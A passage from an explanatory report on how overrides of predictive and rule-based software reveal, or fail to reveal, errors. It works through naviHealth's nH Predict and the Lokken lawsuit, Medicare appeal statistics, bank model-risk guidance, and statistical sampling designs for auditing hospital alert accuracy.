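Whether a limit on overrides improves decisions depends on how often the overrides are right. In both rows of the next table, the model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and staff initially override 18 percent of its outputs.

| How staff choose their overrides | Errors corrected | Right outputs reversed | Wrong final decisions, no limit | Wrong final decisions, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
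| As in the earlier example | 14 | 4 | 10 | about 19 |
| At random | about 4 | about 14 | about 31 | about 21 |

A 1 percent limit nearly doubles the mistakes of the first group and cuts those of the second group by about a third. The override rate is the same for both groups, so a manager can't tell from it whether she needs a limit. She has to check a sample of overrides first.

The evidence on pretrial decisions supports limits on overrides in some settings, because most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But about one judge in ten did better, and a uniform limit would also stop those judges from correcting errors. No published study has compared the recommendations of naviHealth's case managers with the model's projections, so nobody outside the company can say whether the target prevented more mistakes than it caused.

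The argument from consistency depends on the model's inputs including the relevant facts. NaviHealth ran nH Predict when a patient arrived at the nursing home, but the patient might get an infection or fall a week later. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni told Ross and Herman that nobody can know at admission what will happen afterwards. Two patients with identical projections may therefore need stays of very different lengths, and treating them alike would be a mistake. If past patients left early because they could not pay, following the projections would also consistently repeat that unfairness for new patients.

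The two kinds of mistake also differ in their consequences. An unnecessary week in a nursing home costs the insurer money and exposes the patient to some risk of infection. Discharging a patient a week too early can put them back in the hospital or leave their family with a large bill. The target, as Ross and Herman describe it, restricted only stays that ran over the projection. It therefore pushed staff toward discharging patients too early, which saved the insurer money, whichever mistake was more common.

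A limit based on a review of the overrides would avoid some of these problems. If an insurer found that one case manager often extended stays without a medical reason, it could require approval for her extensions and let other case managers keep their discretion. It could also exempt specific circumstances, such as a prescription for intravenous antibiotics that runs past the projected date.

### Medicare's rules on individual decisions

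Medicare's rules require a decision about the individual patient. In *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 case about physical therapy in nursing homes, a judge ruled that patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need and that reviewers could not use unauthorized blanket rules to deny claims.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that regulates Medicare Advantage, applied this principle to software in a rule that took effect in 2024. Insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the specific patient's circumstances, and cannot rely on an algorithm that ignores them. CMS told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay, but may not end care based on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

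These rules clearly forbid insurers from stopping payment just because a projected date has arrived. Their effect on agreement targets is less clear, because a target applies to a group of patients and does not formally decide anyone's coverage. NaviHealth said that its physician reviewers assess each patient individually. Toby Edelman, an attorney at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, argued that performance goals based on the algorithm violate *Fox v. Bowen* because an assessment is hardly individual if the algorithm already contains the number of days.

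An insurer could comply with the rule and still weaken its purpose by counting the days its clinicians add to the model's projections. Even a clinician who reassesses every patient would then have a reason to reach the model's answer. The rule, as CMS described it, also doesn't require insurers to measure how often their projections are wrong.

### The Lokken lawsuit

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, in the advocate's newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

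In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law preempted them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. The remaining question is whether the company broke that promise by using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs could win without proving that the model was inaccurate.

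UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, but the court refused. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 9, 2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how the tool works, why it was developed and whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce performance evaluations and records of pay and discipline since November 2017 for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. Those records could show whether the former employees' accounts of discipline are typical.

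The magistrate judge did not decide whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, because that dispute concerns the merits of the case. She also ruled that the company need not produce the model's data, rules or source code. Outsiders may therefore learn a good deal from the documents about the pressure on staff but be unable to test the model's accuracy.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. The order also sets a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027.

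On August 10, UnitedHealth asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs, who want to recover part of the premiums that members paid, objected in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came more than a year after the deadline. HEALTH CARE un-covered reported that by late September, the recent filings were mostly routine scheduling orders and a new answer from the company. The scheduling orders may have changed some dates, and the case was still heading toward the decision on whether to certify a class.

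### The claim of a 90 percent error rate

The lawsuit is best known for alleging that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90 percent error rate. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* bases this rate on how often denials are reversed, not on a comparison of projections with patients' needs. It alleges that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed, either in the company's internal appeals or by an administrative law judge. The complaint makes this claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but cannot yet prove.

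The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. If both figures were right, then out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18, and nobody would review the other 9,980. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all the unreviewed denials were correct, to 99.98 percent, if all of them were wrong. Patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and someone to help them, so the 20 appeals are a poor guide to the rest.

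The 0.2 percent figure is doubtful because the complaint takes it from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. Medicare Advantage members appeal far more often. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, they appealed about 12 percent of denied requests for advance approval in 2023, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded.

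Better figures for nursing homes come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12 percent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95 percent of those they appealed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17 percent of all the denials were wrong. The share could be as high as 99 percent, because nobody reviewed the unappealed denials.

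NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 percent of those. Insurers overturned 97 percent of its denials that patients appealed. That figure covers only appealed denials, but *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, by LeadingAge, an association that represents nursing homes, treats it as the rate at which contractors' algorithms or AI tools get decisions wrong. If naviHealth had received 1,000 requests and its patients had appealed as often as the average, it would have denied 140, patients would have appealed about 25 of those denials, and insurers would have reversed about 24. Reversals would be 97 percent of the appeals, 17 percent of the denials and 2.4 percent of all the decisions.

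These figures also cover admission to a nursing home, not the length of the stay. A current and a former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had also used nH Predict to screen admission requests, but the current employee said the company stopped in the summer of 2023. If that is right, the model was not used in the June 2024 decisions that the inspector general counted.

A reversal can also happen for reasons other than a mistake. The provider may send records that the first reviewer never saw, or the insurer may decide that a dispute costs more than the care. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Almost all of those denials may have been wrong, but a company that grants nearly every appeal regardless of merit could have the same rate. HHS OIG concludes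 that some patients were wrongly denied necessary care and that the denials nobody appealed are a concern, but it does not infer an error rate.

Even reviewing every denial would not give the error rate of nH Predict. Patients who recover and go home by the projected date never receive a denial, so a review of denials would miss most cases in which the model was right or predicted too long a stay. A physician also reviews the case before a denial, so some of the wrong denials may be the physician's errors.

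The inspector general's office also estimated how often denials are wrong by having experts review denials from 2019, rather than relying on appeals. It found that 13 percent of insurers' prior authorization denials were wrong, the American Physical Therapy Association reported (APTA, 2022). This is compatible with patients winning more than 80 percent of their appeals, if most people who appeal have good cases. For example, if 13 of every 100 denials are wrong and patients appeal 12, they could win 10 of those appeals. The error and appeal figures come from different years, and the 13 percent covers all kinds of care. For nursing-facility admissions in 2024, reversals alone came to 17 percent of denials.

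## How to audit accuracy when overrides are the only routine signal

The inspector general's reviewers read a sample of case files to estimate how often insurers wrongly denied care. A hospital that logs overrides can check its alerts the same way and use the log to help decide which alerts to look at first.

### Choosing alerts to inspect

When doctors override a rule's alerts almost every time, either the alerts are mostly wrong or the doctors are ignoring good advice. Both problems need attention, so it is sensible to start an audit by ranking rules by overrides. The ranking should use the number of overrides as well as the rate. A rule with 19 overrides in 20 alerts has a higher rate than one with 4,000 in 5,000, but it wastes far less time.

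Hospitals often have expert panels refine or retire irrelevant alerts, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). Some rules can be fixed by adding missing information. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, a study from the Brigham, suggests that dose alerts take account of dialysis and that weight alerts skip protocols that don't depend on weight. Hospitals can also correct the data behind an alert. The Brigham's old software offered to delete a recorded allergy when the prescriber reported that the patient didn't have it. The researchers think a similar prompt might help in the newer commercial system, where prescribers noticed false allergies but rarely removed them.

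A panel still needs a way to decide which rules are failing. The same paper mentions a benchmark of at least 60 percent acceptance, based on expert opinion, but adds that no threshold is established. Few medication alerts would meet it, since clinicians typically override between about half and nearly all of them. Whether an alert meets the benchmark also depends on how the hospital presents it. In the Philadelphia warfarin trial, clinicians accepted alerts for the same pair of drugs about four times as often when overriding took extra steps.

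Retiring every rule below the benchmark would delete some good ones. For example, a rule might produce 200 alerts a year, 120 of them correct. If doctors override 102 of the correct alerts and 76 of the 80 wrong ones, they accept only 11 percent. Deleting the rule would remove 120 correct warnings, including 18 that doctors were acting on. With a clearer display, doctors might act on more of the other 102. In the log, this rule looks the same as one that is nearly always wrong. Doctors' stated reasons may not help either, since the 15 interactions that Brigham prescribers called inaccurate were all real.

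Comparing override rates across alert types can also help show what to repair. Ray and colleagues argue that similarly high rates for every type suggest fatigue, which more specific alerts might reduce. If instead clinicians wrongly dismiss one type more often than the rest, they may be misjudging that hazard. Showing its severity more clearly could then work better than narrowing the rule, which could make it miss dangerous cases.

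### Noticing a malfunction

The override rate can also reveal that something has suddenly changed. If a rule produces 500 alerts a month and doctors normally override 80 percent, chance will usually move the monthly rate by about two percentage points. A jump to 90 percent the week after a software update is a good reason to inspect the rule that day. The cause may be a programming error, but it could also be a new group of trainees or a redesigned screen.

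Monitoring override rates can reveal a fault only if users override faulty output at a different rate from correct output. In Allegheny County, where a database fault gave hotline workers wrong risk scores, workers overrode wrong mandatory labels only 9 to 18 percentage points more often than right ones. A fault that made another 20 percent of the labels wrong would have raised the override rate by only about two to four points, which a manager could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

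A rule that stops working produces no alerts and so no overrides. The overall override rate may even improve if users had often overridden that rule's alerts. Hospitals therefore need to watch the number of alerts per 100 orders for each rule, along with the share that users override.

### What US bank supervisors advise

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much money they might lose, and their staff sometimes override the output. In 2011, US supervisors advised banks to analyze these overrides as part of monitoring. The guidance, available in a copy from the agency that insures bank deposits (FDIC, 2024), describes overrides as a sign that a model has limitations or is not performing as intended. It says a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve the model's performance, is "often a sign" that the model needs revision.

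Those two tests can give different results. Most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode the algorithm no better than at random. If such judges overrode it often, it would fail the first test, but their overrides would not show that they had improved on it.

The second test is more informative but harder to run. A bank can check the overrides that approved a loan by seeing whether the borrower repays, but it can't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A court has the same problem with defendants it detains.

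The supervisors recommended that banks supplement override analysis with *outcomes analysis*, which compares a model's outputs with what happened, and *benchmarking*, which compares them with another model's. They cautioned that a difference between two models does not prove that either is wrong, and that close agreement can falsely reassure a bank. The same cautions apply to comparing a model's outputs with a person's judgments.

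On April 17, 2026, the main federal bank supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not mention overrides. It keeps outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, and encourages banks to use feedback from the people who work with a model. The Federal Reserve letter introducing it gives no reason for dropping the passage on overrides, so the omission isn't evidence that supervisors rejected the idea.

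The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. It excludes simple rule-based software, the kind that produces most medication alerts, as well as generative and agentic AI. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded its older guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time.

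On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners who review banks' use of generative and agentic AI. It creates no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) suggests that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether human oversight was effective. These records would show that staff sometimes stepped in, but a bank would still need to check whether they did so in the right cases.

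### Sampling overridden and accepted alerts

Suppose a hospital's system shows 10,000 alerts in a year and doctors override 9,000. The hospital can randomly sample 200 overridden alerts and 200 of the 1,000 accepted ones, then have reviewers decide whether the hazard stated in each alert applied to the patient. In this example, the reviewers find that 12 of the sampled overridden alerts (6 percent) and 100 of the sampled accepted ones (50 percent) were correct.

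| | Overridden alerts | Accepted alerts | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the year | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Correct among those reviewed | 12 (6%) | 100 (50%) | 112 |
| Estimated correct in the year | 540 | 500 | 1,040 (10.4%) |
| Estimated wrong in the year | 8,460 | 500 | 8,960 (89.6%) |

The hospital can't just divide 112 by 400, which would give 28 percent. Accepted alerts make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the year's alerts, so each group has to count according to its real size:

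p = 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 50% = 10.4%

The uncertainty comes from both samples. Statisticians square each group's share of the alerts and multiply it by the variance of that group's result:

variance = 0.9² × (0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200) + 0.1² × (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200)

The square root is about 1.55 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 7.4 to 13.4 percent. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the overridden alerts, because there are many more of them.

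The audit also gives estimates of *a* and *b*, which the hospital could not get from the log. Doctors overrode an estimated 540 of the 1,040 correct alerts, so *a* is about 52 percent. They overrode 8,460 of the 8,960 wrong ones, so *b* is about 94 percent. The interval for *a* is wide, from about 38 to 66 percent, but doctors are probably missing hundreds of correct warnings a year.

Reviewing equal numbers of overridden and accepted alerts gives a more precise estimate for accepted alerts, where doctors may have followed bad advice, but a less precise estimate of the overall share of correct alerts. If the hospital cared only about the overall share, it could review about 325 overridden alerts and 75 accepted ones, which would cut the margin of error from 3.0 to 2.6 points. Halving the margin would take about four times as many reviews.

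### Making the sample trustworthy

Reviewers can judge alerts more fairly when the sample includes both accepted and overridden ones. The hospital can shuffle the charts, hide the doctor's response and ask reviewers to judge each alert using only the information in the chart when the alert appeared. The 2011 bank guidance recommended that validators generally have no stake in whether a model passes, and the same principle would exclude the team that wrote the alert rules from the review.

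The 10.4 percent estimate holds even if the log records some overrides as acceptances, as at Samsung, provided the hospital samples at random from each logged group. These errors would make the estimates of *a* and *b* wrong, though, so after judging the alert, reviewers should check whether the doctor ordered the same drug again.

When the same patient triggers repeated alerts, the usual margin of error is too small. At the Alabama hospital that Masud and colleagues studied, patients with at least one allergy alert in 2023 had an average of 11.1, and some had far more. Two alerts about one patient's penicillin allergy are likely to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than two alerts about different patients. An auditor can sample patients first, then pick one alert for each, as long as she adjusts the weights for patients with many alerts.

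Even a low rate of reviewer mistakes can matter more than sampling error. If reviewers judged 3 percent of the incorrect alerts among the overrides to be correct, they would add about 250 false hazards to the 540 real ones, and the estimate of *a* would rise from 52 to about 61 percent. Having a second reviewer check every alert that the first calls correct would catch many of these mistakes with little extra work, because there are only about 12 such alerts among the 200 overrides. Reviewers would also have to recheck some of the alerts called incorrect, or they would miss mistakes in the other direction.

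### A third sample for missed hazards

To estimate sensitivity, the hospital needs a third sample, from orders without alerts.

Suppose the alerts came from 10,000 of the year's 100,000 orders, and reviewers read 400 of the 90,000 orders without one. They find four with a hazard that should have raised an alert. That is 1 percent, which across all 90,000 orders would be about 900 missed hazards in the year. The system caught 1,040 of an estimated 1,940 hazards, so its sensitivity is about 54 percent.

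Because this estimate rests on only four cases, the true rate among these orders could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 2.5 percent. That would mean between 250 and 2,300 missed hazards and a sensitivity between about 31 and 81 percent. Even if the reviewers had found no hazards, the system could still have missed about 670.

The hospital can improve this estimate by reading a larger share of the orders for dangerous drugs and then weighting the results, as it did with accepted alerts. It can't ignore the low-risk orders, because if there were 80,000 of them and 0.5 percent contained a hazard, that would be 400 misses.

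Evidence on sensitivity is scarce, perhaps partly because measuring it takes so much reading. Only six of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported sensitivity, and seven reported positive predictive value.

### Running a model silently

A hospital can learn how a model performs without showing its output to anyone during care. The model runs on real patients as they arrive and logs its recommendations, which reviewers later compare with what happened. Ray and colleagues left such trials out of their review because alerts that nobody sees can't cause alert fatigue. These trials are useful for auditing accuracy because doctors can neither override nor follow output they don't see.

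Running a model silently helps most when acting on its predictions would change the outcome, as with nH Predict. If no one saw or used its projections, the length of patients' stays would be a fairer test of them. A silent drug alert likewise lets reviewers see what happened to patients whose doctors did not receive the warning.

Banks have a similar method for model updates. In the *parallel outcomes analysis* that the 2011 guidance recommended, a bank compares the forecasts of the old and adjusted models with the same outcomes. If the adjusted model does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one. A hospital could make the same comparison before switching to a new set of rules. It could also keep a retired rule running silently for a few months to see whether the patients it would have flagged came to harm.

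The main objection to silent periods is ethical, because the system may identify a patient in danger without alerting anyone. A silent period is easier to defend before a tool's launch, when patients receive the care they would have received anyway, than after doctors have come to rely on it. A hospital could limit silent periods to low-risk alerts, or have a pharmacist watch the output and step in for serious cases. The pharmacist would have to record each intervention, because it would leave the trial with one fewer outcome unaffected by the system.

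A hospital also can't learn from silent running how doctors will respond. Results from a pre-launch trial become outdated as patients, drugs and software change. Penda Health avoided some of these problems because it could compare results with a shadow group from the same months.

### Inserting cases with known answers

The Leapfrog Group's test uses fictitious patients to find hazards that a hospital's software misses. A hospital can run a smaller version after every update, or automatically each night. If an order for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole raised an alert on Monday but not on Tuesday, staff would know that something had broken without waiting for a pattern that might never appear in the override log.

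A good set of test cases includes safe orders as well as dangerous ones, because otherwise a system that alerted on every order would score well. For example, one test patient could take ciprofloxacin by vein and an antacid by mouth, a harmless combination that should not trigger an alert.

Test cases alone can't establish a rule's positive predictive value, because it depends on how common dangerous orders are in practice. Suppose a rule catches 90 percent of the dangerous test orders and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. In a clinic where 1 percent of real orders are dangerous, about 15 percent of its alerts will be correct. In a clinic where 5 percent are dangerous, about 49 percent will be correct.

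Designers also tend to write test cases for problems they already expect. Staff may tune their software to a familiar test, and planted patients rarely have the incomplete records that mislead software in real cases. Cases based on the hospital's own past errors, with identifying details removed, would be harder to anticipate.

### Allergy alerts and later evidence

A patient's record sometimes shows later whether an alert was right. A patient with a recorded allergy who takes the drug several times without a reaction probably isn't allergic to it now. Masud and colleagues used this idea to look for false allergy alerts at the 1,306-bed University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, where the alerts are rule-based and interrupt the order.

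In 2023 the system showed prescribers 101,492 drug allergy alerts, and they overrode 98.9 percent. Only 9.7 percent of the alerts were for the exact drug listed as the allergen. The rest were for related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy.

The researchers compared each alert with the hospital's records of drugs it had given. Seventy percent of the alerts were for a drug the patient had received before. In 52 percent, the hospital had given the drug after someone recorded the allergy, which is stronger evidence of tolerance. In 56 percent, the patient had received the drug before and received it again in a new order after 2023. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

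Prescribers' responses barely reflected this. They overrode 98.9 percent of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8 percent when there was no record of it. The difference was statistically significant because there were so many alerts, but it is too small to help find false ones. Prescribers chose "Allergy information not correct" for only 469 overrides, fewer than one in 200.

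Some of the accepted alerts were probably also false. Prescribers accepted only 1,074 alerts, and 718 of these (67 percent) were for drugs the patient had received before, compared with 70 percent of overridden alerts. If earlier use is a fair sign of a false alert, about two-thirds of the accepted alerts were false, and some patients may have needlessly missed the best drug.

Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52 to 70 percent of the alerts. The lower figure is the better starting point, but it still needs checking because the researchers presumed, without confirming, that patients had tolerated the drugs. Some patients may have had a delayed reaction or taken the drug under a *desensitization* protocol, in which staff give gradually increasing doses to a patient who really is allergic. Some drugs, such as vancomycin, can cause a reaction even in patients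 who tolerated them earlier.

The hospital could test the assumption by having reviewers read 200 charts from the 52,776 alerts where the patient had received the drug after the allergy was recorded. If none showed a reaction or special precautions, such cases would probably make up no more than 1.5 percent of the group. That could still be nearly 800 alerts, so the hospital might keep interruptive alerts for patients with a recorded life-threatening reaction. For the rest, the researchers suggest showing the patient's history of tolerance in the alert or replacing the interruption with a passive message.

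Overrides still affect this method. A patient usually gets a drug after a recorded allergy because somebody overrode an earlier alert. If doctors always obeyed the alert, the patient never took the drug, so nobody could observe that she tolerated it. The method will therefore find false alerts mostly where doctors were already ignoring them, and a patient with an old, mistaken record of a penicillin allergy may never be counted.

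### Tracking appropriate responses

Accuracy checks at one point in time don't show whether doctors are becoming less attentive. To detect this, Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses that is statistically significant after allowing for influences such as seasonal workload. They suggest testing the measure by checking whether such falls accompany signs of overload, distrust or desensitization, but have not yet done so.

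A hospital could track this by repeating the audit of overridden and accepted alerts, but it should measure responses to correct alerts separately. In the audit example, accepting a correct alert or overriding a wrong one counts as an appropriate response. Doctors responded appropriately to 500 correct alerts and 8,460 wrong ones, or 89.6 percent of all alerts. If they became so tired that they overrode everything, they would respond appropriately to all 8,960 wrong alerts and none of the 1,040 correct ones, and the overall rate would still be 89.6 percent.

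Among correct alerts alone, the appropriate response rate would fall from 48 percent to zero. With 400 reviews in each audit, a decline of less than about 20 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. A hospital could get more precise results by tracking a few alert rules that it knows are usually correct, because fewer reviews would be spent on false alarms.

### Costs and blind spots

| Method | What it can show | Main cost | Main blind spot |
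|---|---|---|---|
| Override and alert counts | Which rules to inspect, and sudden changes | A database query | Whether any alert was correct |
| Review of overrides only | How many overridden alerts were wrong | Chart review | Errors among accepted alerts |
| Review of overridden and accepted alerts | Positive predictive value, *a* and *b* | Chart review of both groups | Hazards that raised no alert |
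| Review of orders without alerts | Missed hazards, needed for sensitivity | Many charts for each hazard found | Hazards missing from the record |
| Silent running | Accuracy when nobody acts on the output | Delay, plus outcome or chart review | Users' responses, and warnings nobody receives |
| Test cases | Broken rules and missed test hazards | Writing and updating the cases | How often real hazards occur |
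| Later evidence in the record | Likely false alerts in very large numbers | Linking records, plus a sample of charts | Patients who never received the drug |

Chart review takes the most labor. If a chart takes 15 minutes and two people read each one, an audit of 400 alerts takes 200 hours, and the third sample doubles that. McCoy and colleagues observed in 2014 that detailed evaluations were rare because of this labor. They proposed a web dashboard that shows reviewers each alert alongside the patient's history. They also proposed training statistical models on past chart reviews to predict which overrides are justifiable.

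Such predictions could direct reviewers to the most doubtful alerts. But a model trained only on reviews of overrides would have little basis for judging accepted alerts, and one trained on doctors' clicks would learn to predict clicks rather than whether alerts were correct. The hospital would still need people to review a random sample of alerts, including those the model rated unimportant, to find the model's errors.
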